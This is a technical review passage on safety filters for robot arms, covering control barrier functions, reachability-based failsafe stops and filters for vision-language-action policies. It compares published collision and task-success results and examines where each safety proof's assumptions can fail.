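*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) applies the filter at the joints. The velocity of any point on the arm is a linear function of the joint velocities, so each barrier adds one linear constraint to the same program. Morton and Pavone cover a simulated seven-joint Franka arm with 21 spheres and define h as the gap between a sphere on the arm and a sphere around an obstacle. Other barriers cover joint limits, workspace walls and singularities, where the hand loses the ability to move in some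 direction. With 168 constraints, the program ran about 3,000 times per second, or 1,900 when it included the full dynamics of a fast-moving arm. They commanded a hand motion that approached the limit of every constraint, and no h went negative.

If the filter picks the safe action that changes the joint velocities least, it can push the hand of a seven-joint arm well off its path. Morton and Pavone split the change into the part that moves the hand and the part that only rearranges the joints without moving the hand, and penalise both. Where possible, the arm then avoids a glass by moving its elbow while the hand stays on its path.

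Another complication is that motor torque changes acceleration, so it does not appear in dh/dt. The usual remedy is a second barrier, h₂ = dh/dt + a·h, with the condition dh₂/dt ≥ −a₂·h₂. The original condition holds while h₂ is non-negative. For the gripper 15 cm from the glass, h₂ is 0.2 m/s minus the approach speed. A gripper already approaching at 0.5 m/s therefore starts outside the safe set, although it hasn't touched anything.

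Constraints can also conflict. Avoiding a glass may require the elbow to move left while a joint limit prevents it, so no command satisfies both constraints. Morton and Pavone in effect replace the hard constraint with a large penalty for violating it, which they say enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it. They tested all of this only in simulation.

### Three filters for vision-language-action policies

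Morton and Pavone give their filter the obstacle positions. A filter for a vision-language-action policy usually has to work them out from camera images.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present AEGIS in *VLSA* and describe it as the first barrier filter for such policies. At the start of a rollout, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one obstacle most likely to cause a collision. A detector draws a box around it, and data from two depth cameras are used to turn the box into a cloud of points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely outliers, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid represents the hand, and AEGIS ignores the rest of the arm. The barrier h is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid, so the plane separates the two when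 h is positive.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the model has identified the right object, the point filtering is precise, and the ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the obstacle. The robot starts with h above zero and the program keeps it non-negative, so the ellipsoids and their contents stay apart. But the obstacle's ellipsoid may not fully enclose it, because AEGIS discards the fifth of the points farthest from the object's centre. On a wine glass, these probably include parts of the rim and foot, which an ellipsoid around the remaining points need not enclose. Hu and colleagues list overly aggressive point filtering among the causes of the collisions that still occurred.

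AEGIS fixes its obstacle at the start, which fails if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that fits ellipsoids to all the movable objects and updates their positions at every step. This filter has to exempt the object the robot is supposed to touch. Park and colleagues found that one attention head inside the policy π0.5 tends to focus on the object the robot is heading for. Their filter exempts that object and treats the others as obstacles, or treats everything as an obstacle if no object clearly gets the most attention. Like AEGIS, it covers only the robot's hand.

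This exemption depends on the policy that the filter is supposed to check, so the filter loses part of its usual independence from the policy's quality. If the policy heads for a wine glass by mistake, its attention may well be on the glass, and the filter would then stop protecting it. Park and colleagues' data suggest that the attention signal is weakest when the policy fails. In 80 rollouts, attention to the correct target early in the task was higher in a successful rollout than in a failed one about 89% of the time.

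Park and colleagues do not claim a formal certificate. They call their h a practical margin because it adds two conditions that should hold separately, one for each side of the separating plane. That seems too modest, because sliding the plane along its normal can make both conditions hold whenever the sum is non-negative. The more serious gaps are that the program uses a linear approximation of h and that a separate controller with no proven error bound carries out the motion.

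VLPSA (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds its barrier function h from depth data, without needing to name any obstacles. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses the depth data to mark which are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation, ∇²h = f with f negative, in the free space, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. The solution resembles a membrane pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else, so h is smooth and positive in free space. Updating a 1 cm grid over the whole workspace took 262 ms, so VLPSA combines a 3 cm grid with a 1 cm grid around the task, which takes 8.5 ms. A vision model still identifies the objects that the robot may touch, and VLPSA removes them from the map.

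The filter covers the whole arm and any object it holds by placing sample points over their surfaces and imposing one constraint per point. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points so that the surface between the points is also safe. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the arm and a held object avoid collisions if the object stays rigidly in the grip, lies inside a known bounding volume, and starts clear of obstacles. The object never starts clear at pick-up, because it is resting on something. For that case, they rely on the barrier condition, which tends to bring a negative h back towards zero.

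### Collisions with and without the filters

All three groups tested their filters in simulation, using the π0.5 policy on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks. SafeLIBERO counts a collision when the obstacle moves more than about a millimetre. Wilkinson and colleagues also inspect the contacts to exclude simulator artefacts. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) re-tests AEGIS and the operational space filter on the benchmark and adds a filter with five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each cell below gives the percentage of rollouts, first without the filter and then with it.

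| Filter | Collisions | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, original test | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | not given |
| AEGIS, re-run in the VLPSA study | 76.9 → 27.0 | 49.1 → 68.1 | 18.3 → 54.4 |
| AEGIS, Agarwal's re-run | 83.4 → 30.8 | 60.0 → 64.9 | 15.1 → 49.8 |
| Attention-guided, still obstacles | 82.3 → 27.4 | 56.4 → 69.3 | 15.8 → 56.8 |
| Attention-guided, moving obstacles | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |
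| VLPSA | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | 18.3 → 52.1 |
| Operational space filter, Agarwal's re-run | 83.4 → 66.9 | 60.0 → 60.6 | 15.1 → 27.9 |
| Five ellipsoids | 83.4 → 27.0 | 60.0 → 60.3 | 15.1 → 51.7 |

The three tests of AEGIS agree closely. Naming the wrong obstacle is probably not its main problem, because AEGIS still had a collision in 27% of rollouts in the VLPSA study, which supplied the correct names. Filtering also often increases task success. Hu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy knocks over obstacles that then block its target.

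When obstacles move, a filter needs updates on their positions. Park and colleagues gave a filter the exact starting positions but no updates, and collisions occurred in 70.8% of rollouts, hardly better than with no filter.

VLPSA has by far the fewest collisions, and much of this comes from protecting the held object. Without the sample points that protect it, the collision rate was 23.3%. But VLPSA's safe success is no higher than AEGIS's, because it often prevents a collision in a rollout that then fails. On one group of tasks, VLPSA lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept reaching for something the filter would not let it touch.

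The poor result for the operational space filter is not a fair measure of the method. Agarwal kept the filter's published spheres, which do not reach the open fingertips. In one test with a moving obstacle, replacing the ellipsoid around the obstacle with a larger sphere cut the filter's collision rate from 31.7% to 25.8%.

Filtering also caused some failures. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS push the hand up to heights rare in the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically. In Agarwal's tests, the share of rollouts that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter covered several links.

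There is less evidence from real arms. Hu and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrate their filters on Franka arms but give no collision counts. The VLPSA demonstration is still relevant to imperfect data, because its policy had learned from 430 obstacle-free demonstrations and picked up a banana from a cluttered table without a collision. Agarwal counted contacts on a small SO-101 arm, which touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 rollouts with the filter and 13 without it. With the filter, 3 contacts in 16 rollouts is compatible with a true contact rate of about 4% to 46%.

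### Where the proof can fail

The parts of the robot that the filter covers still collide sometimes. The barrier proof rules this out when its premises hold, so at least one premise must fail.

The barrier has to be valid under the robot's actuator limits. A gripper that slows down exactly as the condition requires decelerates at *a* times its speed. At 0.5 m/s, that is 1 m/s² if *a* is 2, but 5 m/s² if *a* is 10, the value used in AEGIS and in Morton and Pavone's tests. Suppose the arm can brake at no more than 2 m/s² while holding a full bottle. With *a* = 10, the filter starts braking when *h* is 5 cm, but the gripper needs 6.25 cm to stop, so it ends up inside the margin. Adding the braking limit to the program does not help, because the program then has no solution. A smaller *a* would work, as would subtracting the braking distance from *h*. AEGIS and VLPSA assume the robot can change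 velocity instantly, so their proofs rely on a low-level controller that tracks the commanded velocity well.

The program must also have a solution at every step. For a robot with velocity commands among still obstacles, it always does, because standing still gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies every constraint whose h is non-negative. The program may have no solution when a person moves a glass towards the arm, when momentum matters, or when a new camera reading puts h below zero. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify in advance that the program stays solvable, but only for linear systems, and an arm's geometry is not linear.

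Engineers therefore need a plan for when the program fails. Park and colleagues command an emergency stop, which is sensible unless something is moving towards the robot. Agarwal's implementation logs the failure and executes the policy's original command, which removes the protection when the constraints are tightest.

Control steps must also be short enough. The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a robot holds each command for some time T. If the gripper moves at the permitted speed a·h for that long, h shrinks to (1 − aT)·h, which is negative if aT is more than 1. With a = 10 and 20 commands per second, aT is 0.5, which is fine in this simple case. Action chunks are more dangerous because T can be much longer. If the filter set the speed only once for a chunk of 16 steps, T would be 0.8 seconds. Even with a = 2, a gripper 15 cm from the glass would travel 16 cm at its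 permitted 0.2 m/s and hit the glass.

Correcting each action separately can take the robot off the original plan, which the rest of the action chunk depends on. For LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues instead correct the whole chunk in one program that constrains every step, but this filter runs only at chunk boundaries, so it cannot react between them. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the chunk as a path to follow and filter the motion along it 150 times per second on the real arm, which seems the better compromise near people.

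### Disturbances and wrong models

Friction, a heavy bottle or a push can make the robot move differently than its model predicts. Suppose this makes h fall faster than planned by up to w, so that dh/dt ≥ −a·h − w. The earlier argument then gives h ≥ −w/a instead of h ≥ 0. With a = 2 and w = 0.04 m/s, the gripper may end up to 2 cm inside its 5 cm margin, which leaves at least 3 cm to the glass. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which the robot stays inside a slightly enlarged set.

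Designers can tighten the condition for the worst possible disturbance, but the robot then stays far from its limits even when nothing disturbs it. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the disturbance instead. An observer compares the predicted joint positions with the measured ones and attributes the difference to an unknown torque, which the filter includes in its prediction of dh/dt. To cover the remaining estimation error, the method shrinks each joint's permitted range by ε at both ends. The paper proves that the joints stay within their original limits if a₁·a₂·ε exceeds the largest acceleration that the estimation error could cause. With the paper's gains of 20 and 40, a margin of 0.1 radians covers estimation errors that cause accelerations below 80 rad/s².

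On a simulated seven-joint arm, a standard barrier filter left the joints outside their limits 26% of the time on average. The worst-case filter and the observer-based filter both had no violations, but the observer-based filter's error in tracking the desired motion was 53% smaller.

The theorem applies only if the disturbance varies smoothly, with a known bound on its rate of change, but a bottle striking a table causes an abrupt force. The theorem also assumes that the robot stays safe while the observer settles, which is what the filter is supposed to ensure. The barriers in these tests covered only joint limits, and an observer of joint torques cannot detect an error in the camera's estimate of where a glass is.

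### When a vision model supplies the geometry

In Agarwal's rollouts with still obstacles, the multi-link filter had collisions in 25.2% when it used geometry estimated from images and in 14.4% when it used the obstacle's exact geometry and motion. Better perception would prevent many collisions, but the rest must have other causes, such as the unguarded elbow and upper arm, approximate predictions of how the links move, or another object that nudges the obstacle.

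Most of the reduction in collisions remained despite moderate position errors, with 92% left when the obstacle's ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm and 73% when it was shifted by 50 mm. Filters that predict outcomes a geometric barrier cannot, such as contact forces and the motion of pushed objects, can be far more sensitive to these errors. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) found that a median position error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the benefit of a filter that simulates each candidate motion in advance.

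A vision model can also make errors that no margin covers. In six of 624 rollouts, the model in Agarwal's system chose a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected the wrong object. Clear glass is a particular problem for the bottle task because depth cameras often return no reading for it or measure the surface behind it. If there are three glasses on the table, AEGIS protects only one.

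Hu and colleagues prove that two ellipsoids in a computer's model of the scene will not overlap. This protects the glass only if one of the ellipsoids encloses the real glass, and neither the barrier condition nor the quadratic program provides any evidence of that. The paper's plots show h staying positive throughout a rollout, but the filter computes h from the estimated geometry, so h would stay positive even if the hand hit a glass that the cameras had missed.

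Testing the vision model could supply the missing evidence, but the guarantee would then limit the probability of a violation rather than enforce a hard constraint. If the ellipsoid failed to enclose the glass at some point in at most 2% of rollouts, and all the other premises held, the hand would hit the glass in at most 2% of rollouts. This limit would apply only to scenes like those in the test.

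## Reachable sets and a stop that is always available

A barrier filter limits how fast the arm may approach a glass, but its proof fails if the arm can't brake as hard as the barrier requires. Before the robot begins a new piece of motion, a reachability filter plans a complete stop from the end of that piece and checks that both the motion and the stop are safe. The robot therefore always has a safe stop available.

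### The proof by induction

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies a general version of the argument to arms that work next to people. At every control step, its filter takes the next short piece of the intended motion, adds a failsafe manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest from the end of that piece, and verifies the joined motion. If the joined motion passes, the robot executes that piece; otherwise, it follows the failsafe manoeuvre from the last joined motion that passed.

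The proof has three parts:

- At the start, the robot is at rest in a safe position, and its failsafe manoeuvre is to stay there.
- Suppose that at some later step the robot has a verified failsafe manoeuvre that begins in its current state. If the new joined motion passes, the next piece is safe and ends where another verified failsafe manoeuvre begins.
- If the new joined motion fails, the robot follows the old failsafe manoeuvre, which begins in its current state and stays safe until the arm is at rest.

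In both cases the robot stays safe and still has a verified stop, so by induction this is true at every step. The proof holds for any policy. If the policy proposed a path through a wine glass every time, the robot would stay where it is.

To cover every way the motion could turn out, the filter uses reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the states a system could occupy at a given time under any allowed inputs and disturbances. Thumm and colleagues assume that no part of a person approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, a figure from an industrial standard. If a camera locates a hand to within 2 cm, then 0.2 seconds later the hand could be anywhere within 34 cm of the measured point. The robot's set is a much thinner tube around its planned path, because the filter has the plan and must allow only for tracking error. The joined motion passes if the two sets don't overlap in any time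 interval.

Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the filter computes larger sets that contain them. Thumm and colleagues use capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) around the robot's links and the person's body parts. The extra volume can cause unnecessary stops but can't make the filter miss a collision.

The old failsafe manoeuvre is still valid after the person has moved, because the filter verified it against every position the person could reach before the arm came to rest. This holds provided that the speed limit and the bounds on measurement error and delay are correct.

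The proof also assumes that a robot at rest is safe. This assumption follows the industrial standard for keeping robots and people apart, and under it a person walking into a stationary arm does not count as a violation. The assumption is less convincing if the arm has stopped with someone's fingers between the gripper and the table.

### How much room a stop needs

Suppose a gripper and a person move towards each other, the gripper at 0.5 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the gripper can brake at 2 m/s². The gripper travels 0.05 m before it starts to brake, then takes 0.25 seconds to stop and travels another 0.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.0625 m. Over the full 0.35 seconds, the person covers 0.56 m. The filter must therefore begin the stop when they are about 0.67 m apart, before any allowance for measurement error.

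| Case | Robot travels | Person travels | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 cm | 56 cm | 67 cm |
| Speed reduced to 0.25 m/s | 4 cm | 36 cm | 40 cm |
| Braking at 10 m/s² | 6 cm | 24 cm | 30 cm |
| Braking at 0.5 m/s² | 30 cm | 176 cm | 206 cm |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance. Poor sensing also adds a lot of distance for the same reason. A 3 cm position error and an extra 50 ms of camera delay would add 11 cm, 8 cm of it from the delay.

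The last row matters for the bottle task because the failsafe manoeuvre must satisfy every constraint, and an abrupt stop can spill the contents. Under steady braking at a rate b, the surface of a liquid tilts by arctan(b/g), where g is gravitational acceleration. This is about 3° at 0.5 m/s², 12° at 2 m/s² and 46° at 10 m/s², and sloshing tilts the surface further. A gentle stop at 0.5 m/s² from a speed of 0.5 m/s requires 25 cm of clear space, which may be more than a table allows. The robot could carry the bottle at 0.1 m/s, which reduces the distance to 1 cm, or the designer could decide that protecting the hand matters more than keeping the wine in the bottle. The proof works for whichever constraints the designer chooses.

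### Head plans, backup plans and swept volumes

RAIL (Jung et al., 2024) applies the induction to cloned policies among stationary obstacles. In its tests on robot arms, the policy predicts 32 actions, and the first 8 or 16 form the head plan. RAIL computes the volume that the arm would sweep during the head plan, then looks for a backup plan that stops the arm safely from where the head plan ends. If RAIL can verify both plans, the robot executes the head plan. Otherwise the robot follows the backup plan it already has, and the policy proposes a new plan.

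To find the swept volume, RAIL divides the plan into short intervals of length δ. Suppose a joint starts an interval at angle q with velocity v, and its acceleration never exceeds A. The joint's angle then stays within ½Aδ² of the straight-line prediction q + vt throughout the interval, which gives a range of angles for every joint. For each link, RAIL then computes a volume that contains the link for every combination of angles in those ranges. The union of these volumes over all links and intervals contains everywhere the arm could be during the plan, including between time steps, and RAIL checks that this union does not touch any obstacle.

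The bound A is the maximum acceleration in the demonstrations, slightly enlarged, so the certificate depends on the data even though the proof holds for any policy that stays within the bound. If A is 5 rad/s² and δ is 0.1 seconds, the allowance is 0.025 radians, or 2 cm at a point 80 cm from the joint. If the cloned policy causes accelerations of 10 rad/s², that point can deviate by 4 cm, which is 2 cm beyond the volume that RAIL checked.

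Jerky demonstrations raise A, which makes this part of the certificate more cautious. Smooth, expert demonstrations lower it, leaving less margin for a policy whose successive chunks don't join smoothly. Engineers could avoid this problem by taking A from the motors' limits or by rejecting any plan that exceeds A.

RAIL did best in the simulated maze, even though the policy's training data included wall collisions. Jung and colleagues tested two sizes of maze, with 100 rollouts for each of three random seeds.

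| Method | Safe success, medium maze | Safe success, large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 15% | 15% |
| Backup planner alone | 58% | 49% |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 95% |

The backup planner never hit anything but often failed to find a way through the maze. The policy hit walls, though it nearly always got through. Together they did much better than either alone, and the filter lengthened rollouts by only 11–13%. This is strong evidence that a reachability filter can compensate for unsafe training data, at least for a point robot in a maze with a known layout.

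Moving a can from a cluttered table to a bin was harder. Although all 184 training demonstrations were safe, the unfiltered diffusion policy was in collision during 27% of its time steps because it pushed the clutter aside. RAIL eliminated the collisions and raised safe success by 10 percentage points, but the rollouts took nearly twice as many steps. Some of the arm's new behaviour was useful, such as turning the gripper to descend safely, moving the can to make room for the fingers, and taking a different path past a cereal box.

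Those averages hide a large spread. Jung and colleagues trained eight versions of each type of policy with different settings and measured how much RAIL changed safe success, in percentage points:

| Policy | Worst case | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 8 actions executed | +4 | +16 | +9.25 |
| Diffusion, 16 actions executed | −14 | +10 | +2.25 |
| ACT, 8 actions executed | −4 | +8 | +2.00 |
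| ACT, 16 actions executed | −18 | +4 | −7.20 |

The project page gives only the favourable averages, those for 8 actions. Longer head plans probably do worse because the whole plan has to be clear of obstacles before the robot may execute any of it. ACT may gain less than the diffusion policy because it normally outputs the same chunk for the same observation, so running it again doesn't produce an alternative.

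With RAIL, the real Franka arm carried the bottle past the wine glasses safely. Jung and colleagues don't report the number of rollouts, so this result shows that the method can run on a real arm but not how often it works. Each plan took 0.42 seconds to compute. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 67 cm in that time, so this version is suitable only for stationary obstacles.

RAIL also has to compute the next plan while the robot is still executing the current one, so it must predict what the policy will observe when the current plan ends. This is easy when the observations are joint angles and the positions of stationary objects. For a policy that uses camera images, RAIL would have to predict the next image, which Jung and colleagues name as a main limitation.

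### When a safe correction ruins the task

The induction shows that the arm will not hit anything, but the robot may still fail to deliver the bottle. Many filters prevent a collision by pushing the arm off its path, which can leave it somewhere from which nobody demonstrated the task. The policy may then move the arm further away or straight back towards the obstacle, and the filter has to correct it again.

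The best evidence for this on a real arm comes from *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). Huang, Chang and colleagues tested a Franka arm on two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle across the direct path in every rollout. They trained two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations that took the direct path, and ran 20 rollouts per condition. Every rollout without a filter had a collision, and none did with a barrier filter like AEGIS. But with the filter, π0.5's success rate fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. GR00T's fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task, a difference of one rollout.

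The filter still raised safe success from zero in all four cases. But few people would keep using a robot that finishes one rollout in twenty, and users would be strongly tempted to switch the filter off.

This can happen to any controller, cloned or not, that cannot recover from an unfamiliar position. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a hard-coded controller stacked blocks under a safety filter. Most of its failures occurred because the filter moved the gripper into a pose from which it could no longer grasp the block.

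However, most of the barrier filters tested on SafeLIBERO raised task success, since a policy that knocks over an obstacle often can't finish the task. The VLPSA filter of Wilkinson and colleagues also tries to limit how much it disrupts the policy's motion. Its optimisation includes a condition that pulls the hand back towards the action chunk's path. The optimisation can relax this condition for a penalty but can never relax the barrier, so the hand leaves the path only as far as the barrier requires.

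The two sets of results are compatible. A filter helps with the task if a small correction prevents an accident that would have ended the rollout, but hurts if the arm must take a long detour, as it had to in all of Huang and colleagues' rollouts.

### Braking along the path

If leaving the path causes the trouble, a filter could keep the robot on the path and change only its speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, PACS, which applies the failsafe induction of Thumm and colleagues to policies that output action chunks.

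PACS first turns each chunk into a smooth motion. It adds the policy's proposed joint movements to the current joint angles to get waypoints, then computes the fastest trajectory through them that respects limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Because the planner enforces these limits, PACS does not need to estimate an acceleration bound from demonstrations, as RAIL does. It then runs the induction up to 1,000 times per second, with a failsafe manoeuvre that brakes along the same trajectory. When a person comes near, the arm slows down or stops on its path and continues once there is room.

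This works only if slowing the arm doesn't give the policy inputs unlike its training data. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so that a paused arm looks the same as one moving through the same position. Their simulations don't fully follow this design, because the policy received poses from the last two time steps, from which a network could infer speed.

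#### Separation limits and energy limits

PACS can enforce either a separation limit or a contact-energy limit. The separation limit requires the robot to be at rest whenever a person could reach it. The contact-energy limit allows the robot to keep moving, provided its kinetic energy at any possible contact stays below a threshold for pain or injury. A handover needs the contact-energy limit because the gripper has to come close to the person's hand.

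The threshold depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the body part could be trapped. The table shows some of the limits that Thumm and colleagues collected, and the very low one that Römer and colleagues used for a fork near an eye. The last column gives the equivalent speed for each limit, calculated from ½mv² with a moving mass of 4.3 kg, roughly the effective mass of the arm in one of Thumm and colleagues' tests.

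| Contact | Energy limit | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt tool, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand trapped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Blunt tool, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Fork, eye | 0.001 J | 0.02 m/s |

For a sharp edge, the permitted speed is four times lower if a hand can be trapped, so it is useful to prove that trapping is impossible. Thumm and colleagues rule out trapping against a table, for example, if the hand cannot reach the table in time, the gap between the robot and the table is wider than the hand, or the robot is moving away from the table. They apply a similar test to pairs of robot links.

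Energy limits let a robot get much more done. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm working in the same space. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8% of the distance it would have covered along its path without a filter. A robot that recomputed the necessary separation at every step covered 59%. With energy limits and the test for trapping, the robot covered 93%.

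They also measured contact forces for four tool shapes and five body parts, five times each, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand in these tests, so the results are evidence that the filter controls the robot's energy but not that it detects people reliably.

Unlike the separation limit, the energy limit depends on people not moving into a painful contact themselves. This condition excludes ordinary movements. A hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, so at 1.6 m/s it carries 0.77 J, which is more than the 0.49 J limit even if the robot is standing still.

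#### Simulated tasks

Römer and colleagues added a ball moving across the tabletop to three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The diffusion policy was trained on 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates over 100 rollouts per task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hand controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
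| Joint-space trajectory, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, separation limit | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, energy limit | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| One action at a time, energy limit | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Braking itself caused almost no loss in performance, since PACS did as well as the same system with its filter off. But even with the filter off, the system had already lost 21 points compared with the original policy. The policy outputs hand movements, which a solver has to convert into the joint movements PACS needs. Römer and colleagues think small errors in this conversion caused most of the loss on the nut task. Their claim that PACS stays within 5% of the unsafe policy is therefore true only if the baseline already includes the conversion. Anyone adding PACS to a working policy of this kind would see the full drop from 91%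 to about 70%, although a policy trained to output joint movements would avoid the conversion.

Average success under the energy limit was 28 points lower when the filter handled one action at a time than when it planned through the whole chunk.

#### Tasks with people

The tests with people used a Franka arm, with 30 rollouts per condition. The policies were trained on 50 demonstrations per task and output joint movements directly. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the feeding task, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

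| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every rollout without PACS contained a violation, so none counted as a safe success. Adding PACS eliminated the violations, and every success was then safe.

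Römer and colleagues define the constraint in terms of reachable sets, so a violation of the separation limit means that the person could have reached a moving robot, not that the two touched. The 67% violation rate for sorting is therefore not a collision rate. PACS enforces the same condition that the metric counts, so its zero violations show that the software works as designed. They do not show whether people stay under the assumed speed limit or whether the sensors locate them accurately. Thirty rollouts without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10%.

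The success rates don't have this problem, and they support the argument for keeping the path. In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of rollouts with PACS and 43% with a barrier filter, a difference unlikely to be chance. The recorded hand positions show why. PACS kept the arm inside the region the demonstrations covered, while the barrier filter often pushed it out when the person reached across. The policy then usually took a few seconds to recover, and sometimes never did.

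With nobody in the workspace, PACS's time-optimised trajectories also cut the average duration of the sorting task from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds, while the success rate stayed at 93%.

### An obstacle that stays on the path

Path-consistent braking relies on the obstacle moving away, as a hand reaching across the table eventually will. If the policy's path goes through a stationary wine glass, PACS stops the arm in front of it. The policy then receives nearly the same image and joint angles and outputs nearly the same path, so the arm stays there. A barrier filter can get stuck in the same way, but it lets the arm slide past if the policy's command has a sideways component. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

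One way out is to ask the policy again, as RAIL does, in the hope that different noise produces a different path. It may help to move the arm first. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, save arm positions that seem safe as the robot works. When a learned predictor expects a collision or a dropped object, the robot returns to a saved position and the policy tries again from there. They tested this with the policy π0 on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 rollouts per task:

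| Method | Success | Rollouts with an arm hazard | Rollouts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Ask again without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Return, then ask again | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Hazards for an arm include getting stuck as well as colliding. A version that only stopped when it detected a hazard almost never completed a task. SafeLoop offers no certificate, because it counts a saved position as safe only if the predictor rates its risk as low. However, it could be combined with a reachability filter, which could verify the return path like any other plan. Lou and colleagues note that going back cannot undo a spill, and that a deterministic policy may repeat its mistake.

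Another approach is to choose the plan and its backup together. RAIL samples a plan from the policy before looking for a backup, and many plans have none. In *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025) generate both by denoising them together, starting from noise. They aim to sample a plan x and a backup k with probability proportional to p(x)·p(k)·V(x, k), where p(x) is the policy's own distribution over plans and p(k) is a prior over backups. V is zero if the pair violates a constraint, and otherwise it is larger the less the backup has to change the plan.

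At each stage, the method generates several candidates for the finished plan and for the finished backup, computes V for every pair, and moves both samples towards the pairs that score well. It doesn't use the slope of V, so V can include a yes-or-no collision check. The resulting pair is still a sample and may violate the constraint, in which case an optimisation step has to correct it. In simulated tests, the method performed tasks better than filtering a finished plan did, with no loss of safety.

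Both approaches need a policy that sometimes proposes a different route. Lazzati and colleagues saw little such variation in the policies they trained. If every demonstrator passed the glass on the same side, drawing more samples may not produce a path on the other side.

Huang and colleagues therefore kept 50 direct demonstrations per task and varied how they collected the remaining 150. One set contained curved and offset paths on an empty table, and the other contained routes over and around an obstacle. The filter was on for all the results below, and none of these rollouts had a collision.

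| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The number of demonstrations was the same in every row, so the improvement comes from their variety. In their benchmark study, Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may require different data rather than more of it. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of rollouts after training on 100 direct drawer demonstrations and 100 sponge demonstrations with detours.

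In these results, inefficient demonstrations were useful. The policy learned from curved paths across an empty table how to continue from places where the filter might push it. A data-cleaning step might well remove such paths because they are inefficient.

Huang and colleagues also give a short theoretical argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p_new the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution the robot visits under the filter. If p_new is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then so is any mixture of p₀ and p_new. This follows from the triangle inequality. The result concerns only which states the data cover, not whether the policy succeeds in them. It also treats p_S as fixed, although training on new data changes the policy and therefore the states it visits.

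The filter was still needed after training on better demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of rollouts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on routes around an obstacle. With obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types or positions, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

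## Guarantees built into the policy

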